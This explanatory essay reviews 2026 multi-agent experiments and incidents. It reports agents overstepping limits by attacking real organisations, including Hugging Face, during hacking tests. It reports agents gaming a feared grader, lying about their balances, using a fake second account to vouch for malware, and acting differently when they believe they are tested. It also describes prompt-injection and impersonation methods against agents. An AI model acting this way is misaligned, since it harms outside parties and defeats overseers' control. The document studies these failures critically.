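Agents are bad at working out whose instructions to accept. The program puts the owner's rules, a stranger's email and the text of a web page into the same prompt, and the model processes all of it as one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark where each part came from, but the model has to be trained to act on them, and the sender of an email can disguise its text as something else.

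Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Someone puts text where a model will read it, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction, even though they have no authority to give one. The text can be in a message to the agent or, in indirect prompt injection, in a document or website that the agent opens for another reason.

One researcher used the indirect form on Ash. He proposed that they write a constitution for the chat server together, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and he later added rules that led Ash to try to persuade other agents to shut down and to remove people from the server. Ash also sent the link to Jarvis without being asked, which gave the researcher a way to reach a second agent.

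Impersonation can have a similar effect. When a researcher changed his display name to match Ash's owner's, Ash noticed that the account number was wrong and refused to cooperate. The trick worked in a new private conversation, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicion. Ash deleted its memory and instruction files and accepted a new administrator. After the two weeks ended, another researcher posing as the owner got Ash to email an invented accusation to all its contacts, and several people wrote to her within minutes asking about it.

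Shapira and colleagues argue that prompt injection is a structural feature of language models, not a bug that developers can fix. Even if they are right, not every successful injection has to cause damage. The number that exposed the impostor stays the same across conversations, so ordinary code could check it before allowing a deletion. The runtime could also ask the real owner to confirm. Such checks are harder when an agent works across many services that each identify people differently, and they don't stop harmless-looking actions that nobody thought to restrict.

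### When the agents held firm

The paper also describes five attempts that the agents mostly resisted. One researcher tried to get an agent to spread malicious instructions to others by hiding them in coded text and an image, and by posing as an administrator. The agent read the hidden text and refused. Another agent refused to forge the sender of an email, even after the researcher explained it was a harmless exercise.

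Jarvis, which had given away the bank details, refused to alter them when a researcher claimed that the account number was wrong. The researcher pointed out that Jarvis could access the stored emails directly, but Jarvis replied that it would use only the normal email interface. It could have changed the record, so its earlier disclosure didn't come from a general willingness to do whatever it was asked.

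Agents sometimes protected each other. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, and only Mira agreed. When the two later exchanged summaries of their day, Doug warned, without being told to, that the requests looked like an attempt to explore their systems, and Mira said it would stop complying. Agents can therefore share good advice through the same kind of messages that Ash used to pass on a compromised document.

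Agreement between agents can also make a decision look better supported than it is. Doug and Mira both rejected an email whose sender claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over his Discord account. They were right, and congratulated each other. But they had checked the story by asking the Discord account, and an impostor using that account would have given the same answer.

Much of the worst damage in the study involved Ash, which ran on Kimi, while several of the better episodes involved the Claude agents. These results don't fairly compare the models, because researchers chose which agent to test and how hard to push it.

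### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and looks much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and communities for particular subjects. People can read it, but only agents are supposed to post, which they do through a programming interface instead of a web page.

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) covers 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments, from Moltbook's first day to 31 July. In most exchanges, an agent comments on something and the author does not reply. Reddit has far more back-and-forth. In the long conversations between two copies of Claude, the program required a reply on every turn, whereas an agent on Moltbook can post and leave.

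Attention on Moltbook is very unevenly shared. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. It also cites Manik's finding that 18.4% of posts contained language encouraging readers to do something. Agents that can only talk could respond only with more posts, but agents reading Moltbook may have access to somebody's email or files. No accompanying figure shows how many readers did what the posts encouraged.

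Researchers disagree about how much of this activity agents carry out on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that language models drive every participant without human involvement. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the site restricts people only at the interface and that agents "may operate autonomously".

The first assumption is doubtful. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that the site had no way of checking whether an agent was a language model or a person using a short program. *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), their report, says that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and concludes that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

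That conclusion also goes beyond the evidence, because the number of owners doesn't show who wrote the posts. One person might register thousands of agents that never post, or leave a single agent running unattended for months. The count of owners may also be incomplete, since *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes linking an agent to a person as optional.

Many posts probably fall somewhere in between. For example, Ash's owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it, and Ash published a long account on Moltbook of how it had protected the secret password. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a credential. Ash wrote the post, but it wouldn't have done so that day without the request. The patterns of replies and votes are real whoever was behind them, but they are much weaker evidence of how language models behave when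 left alone.

### The exposed database

On 31 January, a few days after Moltbook opened, Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read the site's database. Moltbook's founder had an AI system write all the code, and the database lacked a setting that limits who can see what. It contained login tokens for the 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations included working passwords for paid services such as OpenAI's, which the agents had shared as if the conversations were private.

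Anyone could also change the database's contents, which Wiz demonstrated by rewriting an existing post. The site's team fixed the faults in stages and closed the last one a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact.

On an ordinary social network, the ability to edit posts would allow vandalism and false news. On Moltbook, it also let outsiders put instructions in front of thousands of agents, under the name of an account those agents had reason to trust. Anyone with a stolen token could have done the same by posting as that token's agent. Wiz describes this as a risk and doesn't report that anybody exploited it. The damage from such a post would depend on the tools its readers had, which Moltbook neither controls nor records.

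### The missing comparison

None of these projects ran the same agents with talk alone. The AI Village has tried removing the chat, and has tried single agents in place of groups, but it hasn't removed the tools and left the chat. Studies of Moltbook compare it with Reddit, which has human members.

Some of the harm was possible only because the agents had tools. An agent can't send false claims to a charity without email or delete its owner's files without a command line. Other mistakes began as talk, and tools gave them consequences, but it isn't clear whether tools also made them more likely. The agents might have believed in o3's contact list just as readily if they had only been pretending to plan an event, and Ash might have made the same escalating apologies without a memory to erase.

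Researchers could test this by replaying the same messages to agents without tools and recording what they agree to. Their responses might well differ, since Rodríguez and colleagues found that models refused less often when tools were merely visible. The test would be easier for *Agents of Chaos*, which lasted two weeks, than for the AI Village, where an agent's behaviour in December may depend on a note it wrote in June.

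## May 2026: five simulated towns with 120 tools

Checking an agent's claim in the AI Village often meant searching through emails and notes. In a simulated town, agents can have nearly as many things to do, and the software records every payment, vote and punch. Emergence AI, an American company, ran five such towns in spring 2026 and published the results in May. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. Ravi Kokku, the company's co-founder, told the magazine Shaastra that businesses will need a way to know whether the agents they employ are "drifting from their goals".

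### Ten residents and their tools

Each town has ten agents and more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. Each simulation runs for 15 days, with New York's time and weather, and agents can read live news and search the internet. The same ten characters live in every town, including Kade, who takes risks for research, and Flora, who manages resources.

In each of four towns, a different model plays all ten characters. The models are Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. In the fifth town, Claude and GPT-5-mini play two characters each, and Grok and Gemini play three each. All five towns have the same rules, tools and starting conditions.

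An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. Agents can earn more by presenting their achievements at regular meetings, where the others vote on who deserves a grant. They can also pay each other.

Agents can also steal from anyone standing next to them, taking all of the victim's credits, up to ten. Other tools let an agent punch somebody or set a building on fire, which empties the building for four hours. Agents see in the tool descriptions that these acts are illegal, but the program carries them out anyway.

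Agents make laws at the town hall, where a proposal needs 70% support to pass. Another language-model agent, the Town Hall Administrator, then carries out the approved proposal, for example by amending the constitution or removing a resident. Lawmaking therefore depends partly on a model's judgement, as everything does under Concordia's Game Master, whereas theft and payment follow fixed code.

Agents do everything through tool calls, including speaking and writing in their diaries, and the program discards any other text they produce. The log therefore records both what an agent said and what it did.

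The risk to outsiders depends on what the agents' actions affect outside the towns. A punch or a fire is simulated and changes only the town's database. Web searches reach other people's servers, but they mostly just fetch information. Akkil and colleagues say the towns are not a sandbox, but they base this on the live information that comes in from outside.

### What happened to the towns

The table shows one run of each town. A crime is a successful punch, theft or act of arson. The crime totals come from Emergence AI's web article *Emergence World*, which has the same title as the paper.

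| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | 0 |

The Claude agents passed a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour, although their prompt told them not to vote for everything. This resembles the agreeableness of agents that can only talk. The voting rules may also have contributed, because a proposal passes automatically once six agents besides its author support it, and an opponent who arrives late may never get to vote.

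In the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor hit back at once. Just over an hour later, Flora stole Anchor's credits. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that the models turned to crime because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. That can't explain the crime in the Grok town, where agents were fighting on the first day.

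Crime didn't determine whether a town survived. The Gemini agents all lived, even though they committed the most crimes. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost none, but they all died because they failed to do what they needed to stay alive. They also never voted. Their low crime count is weak evidence of restraint, since agents that do very little also commit few crimes.

In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest the agents may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation, given in the company's web article, is that seven of the ten agents had died.

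Emergence AI also reports that an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Mira ran on Gemini, and the Gemini town lost nobody, so the vote probably took place in the mixed town. It may be weak evidence about the model, since in Rehm's fishing experiments, whether agents accepted their own expulsion depended largely on a single sentence in the prompt.

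### Claims of poverty and the credit ledger

Akkil and colleagues call punches, thefts and arson hard violations. Each has its own tool, so a program can count them. Soft violations, such as lying or offering a bribe, happen through ordinary speech, so somebody has to interpret the words to find them.

The most common confirmed soft violation was a false claim of poverty. An agent would tell one neighbour after another that it had no credits and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, when it still had credits.

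The researchers could check these claims because the program records every payment, theft and reward in a ledger, along with the time. Suppose agent A starts with 3 credits, receives 2 and spends 1. If it then says it has none, the researchers can see from the ledger that it has 4.

To find possible lies, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 actions from the five towns in batches of 50. They then checked every statement it flagged as deceptive against the ledger and other records.

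| Town | Flagged as deception | Confirmed | Part of a declared experiment | Not deception | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The town with no crimes had the most confirmed lies, and all 18 were false claims of poverty. Angelo (2026) wrote *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* before the paper's count of lies came out. The headline is right about crime and survival, but not about honesty.

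However, the Claude agents also had more time to lie. Ten agents lived for 15 days, or 150 agent-days, and told about 0.12 confirmed lies per agent-day. The Grok agents had about 40 agent-days at most, so their rate was at least 0.10. Repeated lies were also counted each time, so telling five neighbours the same lie counted as five. The 29 flagged statements in the Claude town came from about six episodes.

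All 29 date from the tenth day of the log or later, so a one-week test of the Claude town would have found no deception. This supports the company's case for long experiments better than the early violence in the Grok town does.

An agent can make a false statement without deliberately lying. In one Grok case, Mira broadcast that it was dying and needed 1 credit while it held about 15, even though the prompt shows agents their balance on every turn. Mira never used the credits to recharge, which an agent lying in order to survive presumably would have done. It may have been confused about how to stay alive.

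The prompt lists the other residents and roughly how many credits each has, so a listener might have noticed that a supposedly penniless neighbour wasn't poor.

The 11 statements from declared experiments came from Claude agents that planned to publish claims they knew to be false and measure how the town reacted. Akkil and colleagues leave these out of the total of 18 because it is debatable whether an experiment the agents had openly registered is a violation, but a resident who believed the false post would still have been misled.

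It is also unclear whether lying was against the rules. The paper lists deception among the prohibited acts, but elsewhere defines soft violations as breaking no explicit rule, and the prompts it reproduces don't forbid lying. The Claude agents may have obeyed the rules they were given and lied only where no rule forbade it. Running the town again with an explicit ban on false statements would test this.

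### True accusations and unfinished deals

Only 39 of the 81 flagged statements were confirmed as deception. In one false alarm, a Gemini agent complained that Anvil had stolen 5 credits and committed arson. The classifier flagged the complaint as fabricated, but it was true according to the records.

The classifier had no access to the ledger and saw at most 300 characters of detail about each action. It probably missed some lies, particularly lies of omission. The researchers checked only the statements it flagged, so their totals are minimums. The classifier also belongs to the same family as the model in the Gemini town, so it may have been more lenient there.

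The gap between words and deeds was even larger for vote trading. Grok agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. To confirm a bought vote, the researchers looked for a payment, a matching vote and a message making the offer. They list two confirmed trades across the five towns, but both are doubtful. In the Grok town, Flora and Genome voted for each other's proposals, but neither paid the other any credits. In the mixed town, an agent received credits for its vote, refunded them and announced that its support was not for sale. No bribe in any town led to the harm it was meant to pay for.

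In the records, the Grok agents proposed corrupt deals much more often than they completed them, so someone who read only their messages might overestimate how common corruption was. Some deals may have failed for lack of time, because the Grok town lasted only four days.

The researchers count an agent's statements about a resident called Lux as misinformation, because Lux never existed. But an agent that talked about Lux may have believed the town hall's records. Agents in the mixed town had proposed creating Lux, and the town hall had marked the proposal as implemented. The survivors prepared a welcome procedure and published a letter to Lux.

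### Does an agent's company change its conduct?

Emergence AI's boldest claim is that safety is a property of a whole group of agents as well as of each model. Akkil and colleagues use the term "normative drift" for the idea that an agent's conduct shifts towards the norms of those around it. As evidence, they give the share of each model's actions that were violations.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
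|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok's violations fell sharply in the mixed town, where its three agents committed 10 in 2,277 actions. The researchers suggest that a peaceful majority restrained them. Most residents were fairly peaceful, since Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations in this count.

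But the two towns differed in the characters Grok played as well as in the other models present. Grok's rate in its own town covers all ten characters, while in the mixed town it played only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox. Flora and Anchor, who took part in the first fights in the Grok town, ran on Gemini in the mixed one. Even characters on the same model can have very different rates. In the mixed town, Gemini's Flora had a violation rate of 7.8%, compared with 0.6% for its Anchor. A fairer comparison would use only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox in both towns.

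Much of the violence in the Grok town was also retaliation. A Grok agent with fewer violent neighbours has less to retaliate against, so it could become less violent without adopting its neighbours' norms.

The violations by Claude agents also fit retaliation. By Day 10, Flora had twice burned down both Kade's home and the shared library. Kade, which ran on Claude, threatened Flora once and then stole from it twice. Those are the only three violations by Claude agents in 8,168 actions, and the threat shouldn't be in the count, which is supposed to include only punches, thefts and arson.

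Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* that Claude agents "did contribute to the crime" in the mixed town. This follows the company's web article, which says Claude-based agents adopted intimidation and theft there. Both accounts make the behaviour sound more widespread than it was, because Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed no violations. It published a statistical study of aggression in the town and laid 47 bricks for a monument to dead residents.

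Kade's change could be partly chance. If it had committed violations at the same rate in the Claude town as in the mixed town, it would still have had about a one-in-four chance of completing its 1,826 actions there without one. The other nine Claude agents also had no violations there, so chance is a less likely explanation for the town as a whole. But Kade's home was never burned down in the Claude town, so the two runs show how it behaved with and without provocation. They don't show that it learned to steal by watching others.

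The counts of lies don't fit the idea that agents behave worse around badly behaved agents either. Claude agents told 18 confirmed lies among themselves and none in the mixed town. But the mixed town had only two Claude agents, and the lies tended to come in bursts, so this difference could also be chance.

The mixed town's crime total is also uncertain. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, while the company's web article and the press give 352 crimes. Both figures are supposed to count the same three kinds of act, and neither account explains the difference. The paper also gives two figures for Flora's arsons, 28 in the breakdown and 56 in a description of the run. The classifier's total for the town is 600, but that includes lies, failed attempts and mentions of earlier crimes.

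The missing 115 crimes matter for the conclusions about company. If they were real and agents other than Flora and Mira committed them, the pair's share would fall from 91% to 61%. If Grok agents committed all of them, which is unlikely, Grok's rate would be about 5.5%, higher than in its own town. Emergence AI has released the logs, so other researchers can try to settle the total.

### What the prompt encouraged

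The instructions sometimes encouraged the behaviour that the rules prohibited. Each agent had an influence level to maintain, and the prompt suggested ways to do so, such as publishing a blog post, getting a law passed or asserting "social dominance" by punching or threatening someone. It then added that physical violence was criminal. The arson tool's description told agents to use it only if their character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

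Some personas go further. Blackbox's includes the instruction "Take what you can", and Anchor's includes an instruction to create conflict, including through physical confrontations. The crimes are therefore weak evidence of what these models would do without such prompting. But all four models received the same prompts, so the instructions alone can't explain why the Claude town had no crimes and the Gemini town had 683.

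The researchers had reason to include the crime tools, because an agent with no way to steal shows no restraint by not stealing. But offering a tool called "steal" makes stealing an obvious option. In an ordinary business system, an agent would more often do harm by misusing a legitimate tool, such as one for making payments.

The comparison between models is limited too. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the overall pattern was consistent, but their figures come from one run of each town, which they chose as representative. They used cheaper models instead of the companies' best ones, and the version of Grok they used didn't reason before acting. They warn against using the results to rank models.

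Emergence AI has a conflict of interest, because it designed the platform, ran the experiment and wrote up the results, which support its argument that developers need long tests of this kind. It released the prompts and logs, which makes the work easier to check.

Press accounts sometimes made the towns sound more consequential than they were. Gizmodo described each model as being in control of a town, but each town had ten separate agents that argued, voted and sometimes fought. A public monitor of AI incidents also listed the fires, although they burned only simulated buildings. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026) links the fires to the risks of using autonomous AI in the real world.

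Agents had tools in all five towns, so the experiment can't show how much the tools changed their behaviour. Researchers could run the same characters with only speech and diaries, and state in the prompt how much money each one has. They could then see whether Claude agents still claimed to be poor when they had nothing to gain, and whether Grok agents still threatened each other when they couldn't hit anyone.

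### Rules in the prompt and gates in the runtime

The towns restricted agents with prompt rules and gates. A prompt rule states what an agent shouldn't do, and it works only if the model follows it. A gate is a condition that the runtime checks before carrying out a tool call. If the condition isn't met, the call doesn't run, whatever the agent says or believes.

The runtime enforced location requirements but left the laws against theft and arson to the agents. If Flora is at home and tries to steal from Kade, who is across town, the runtime blocks the call because the two aren't close enough. If Flora walks over to Kade and tries again, the theft goes through. Similarly, an agent has to be at a building to set it on fire.

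Akkil and colleagues argue that dangerous tools in real systems should have stronger gates, such as requiring a signed authorisation. They cite mathematical work, including a 2024 proof by Wolf and others, showing that under certain assumptions a prompt can bring out any behaviour to which a model gives even a small probability. A gate can make a particular call impossible even when training has only made misuse less likely. In the refusal experiments with tools, models sometimes recognised that a request was harmful and made the call anyway, which supports having such a gate.

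The five towns don't test this argument, because they all had the same gates and none of those gates blocked the crimes. A direct test would compare two Gemini towns, one with a gate on arson and one without, to see whether the agents in the gated town did less harm overall or just stole and fought more.

Gates would do much less against false claims of poverty. When an agent lies about its balance and a neighbour sends it a credit, the payment is voluntary and meets every condition. Blocking payments would also stop agents from helping a neighbour that really was about to die. The runtime could display the requester's true balance beside each request for credits, but that works only for claims it can check against its records.

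Agents could also add tools by writing code and getting the town to approve it. As a safeguard, another language-model agent had to review the code before the tool became available to everyone. Agents added only two tools in the reported runs, a scanner that they used six times and an audit tool named after Lux that they used three times.

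## Summer 2026: tests that reached real systems

Researchers gave real tools to the agents in the AI Village and *Agents of Chaos*. In July 2026, agents attacked outside companies and people during tests that were supposed to be exercises. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed such cases within two weeks of one another.

All three organisations were measuring how well models can hack. In a typical exercise, an agent must break into a practice target and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The testers had turned off some of the safeguards in customers' versions because they would have hidden what the models could do. Only OpenAI's case involved a large group.

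| Who ran the test | Who acted on outside systems | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A group of about 700 agents | Restricted, but the restrictions failed |
| Anthropic | Single agents, in six separate runs | Open by mistake |
| AISI | Mostly single agents, in 10 runs, some using what others had left behind | Open on purpose |

### A message board nobody had provided

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, so OpenAI gave them no action for talking to each other. But some agents discovered that a service they all used could hold text for others to read. They turned it into a message board, so their real action space was larger than OpenAI had planned.

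*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents wrote. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' reasoning, and a copy of the board. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report.

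Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most agents on the board had tasks they couldn't complete as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

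The shared message board began with a post from an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible and asked if anyone had ideas. Another agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages.

Wijk and colleagues classified about 37,000 messages as sharing information or ideas, 19,000 as questions or requests, 6,700 as reports of results and 3,800 as coordination. Conversations between copies of a model often become repetitive, as Anthropic found with Claude, but over these few days the agents kept developing new projects and ways of communicating. One likely reason is that they had tools, which kept giving them new results to discuss on the board.

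The agents also developed conventions. One created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, and others copied it. The mailboxes eventually held about 19,500 messages. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to verify signatures, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

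### How the agents shared the work

The agent PHASEONE10841 was running low on its budget, the amount of work an agent may do before its run ends. When a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of findings. The newcomer decided to delegate, and while it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

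Agents could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to object to a plan. One agent wanted to replace another agent's missing file. It looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and went ahead when nobody objected. The file's owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes on a riskier plan, received none, and carried on. Agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

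Some agents agreed to experiments that could ruin their own chances. One tried to crash its own environment to see whether it would restart. That agent never reported back, and the others soon warned everybody not to repeat the test.

Other agents sometimes pressured volunteers. One volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, but another agent told it to keep its commitment, saying the result would save hundreds. The volunteer noted in its reasoning that its prospects were already poor, and it seems to have gone ahead.

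Wijk and colleagues call this altruism towards peers. The word may be too strong for many of the volunteers, which had little to lose because they were almost out of budget or believed they had already failed. But agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and they didn't seem to leave the work to others. By contrast, agents in *The Energy Society* donated energy only when their prompt told them to maximise the group's total.

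OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. It believes this habit carried over to situations without the tool, which is a plausible explanation. When it reviewed past training, it found rare cases of agents improvising ways to communicate. According to its separate technical report, training then reinforced this behaviour. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the agents were treating requests from strangers as if they came from teammates.

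### What they wanted from Hugging Face

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce their flags without doing the exercise. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would also check their transcripts for whether they had found the flag in the intended way. They therefore set out to deceive the grader, and attacked Hugging Face to try to find out how the grader worked.

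The agents attacked another company to get around a check they feared the grader would make, but that check didn't exist. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they already had.

OpenAI says one of the agents' main motives was to cheat by looking up solutions, but the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, believe that understanding the grader mattered more. They had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. It labelled the grader as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Most of the agents expressed both motives, so the two accounts are closer than they sound. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

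Neither account describes a wish to harm Hugging Face. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful for the board.

### Who objected

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and decided to continue. The transcripts contradict a July report in Fortune (2026) that the agents didn't know they were hacking and were just completing a task.

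On 11 July, when the attack was growing fastest, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. A few refused. The investigators describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. OpenAI quotes two that refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added "We won't." Nobody has published a full count of refusals, but at most about 50 of the 533 stayed out, and some of those may just have been busy with other work.

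Other agents objected to particular steps. One agent with access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset for permission to see it, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed.

The agent that cast this veto appears, from its name, to be the one that found the Hugging Face login details and made the attack's first breakthrough. It objected to a polite email while it was taking part in a break-in. Like Jarvis with the social security number in *Agents of Chaos*, it seems to have recognised a familiar type of forbidden request without considering the harm it was already doing.

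An agent that hesitated could also resume after a message from another agent. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give permission.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. At least one posted a warning on the board instead, which only other agents read.

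These findings depend heavily on AI analysis. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attackers ran on, to read most of the material. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It may therefore have made the agents look more principled or better organised than they were.

It is also hard to tell how much the group changed each agent's behaviour. The remark that peers were "doing it" suggests some influence, and Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a long-running agent couldn't have achieved alone. But agents elsewhere attacked real systems that summer without such a group. It would help to compare these agents with others that had equally impossible tasks but never found the board.

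### Three organisations breached by single agents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic describes no contact between the agents in these runs.

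The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Claude therefore had reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise, at least at first. Each of the three models involved reacted differently to signs that the targets were real.

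Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Early in the run, it wrote that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose login details Claude collected and used. When automated scanners installed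 the package, Claude took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the computer belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to act as their developers intend). That view is fair for the research model, which stopped when it understood the situation, though Anthropic would have liked it to stop earlier. The view is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic says that models that continued assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but its detailed account describes this reasoning in only two of the four runs.

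Only the newest of the three models stopped. This is weak evidence that newer models behave better, because each model faced a different exercise and two of the models appear in only one run each. Anthropic says it would need more tests to be confident.

### One agent posing as two people

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of two hacking exercises with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they don't represent 19 separate decisions to break the rules.

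A Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project that it seems to have wrongly connected with its task. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong, and thanked this reviewer from the first account. According to excerpts from AISI's technical paper quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), the agent planned to wait a few minutes between the two posts so they wouldn't look coordinated.

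A human maintainer rejected the code. A suspicious member of the public tested it in a sandbox, and the agent briefly gained access to that sandbox. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The agents in these runs were not completely separate. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. This was much smaller than OpenAI's message board, but it also began with text left where another agent might find it.

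AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and hadn't told them to leave real people alone. Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising, given the open internet and the disabled safeguards. AISI says it didn't anticipate behaviour this severe, because the risk had been acceptable with earlier models and it was slow to reconsider. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution, as in many of OpenAI's tasks. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also acted this way when they had the instructions they needed.

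Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed further cases of such behaviour on the same day as AISI.

### Does behaviour in a test predict behaviour outside it?

Agents may behave better when they think they are being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 worked at a fictional company and could blackmail an executive. It did so far more often when it said the scenario was real than when it said it was being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

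However, this comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the researchers didn't assign the beliefs at random. The model formed its own view in each run, and examining the scenario closely might have made it more likely both to notice that the scenario was artificial and to reject blackmail. A stronger test would give the same model the same choice while varying only the evidence that the situation was real.

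Mythos 5 shows the opposite error, acting recklessly because nothing seems real. Its argument about the year is especially worrying because it could apply almost anywhere. A model's training data ends before people use the model, so the actual date may often look wrong. A model that treats an unexpected date as proof of a simulation could make the same mistake in an ordinary job.

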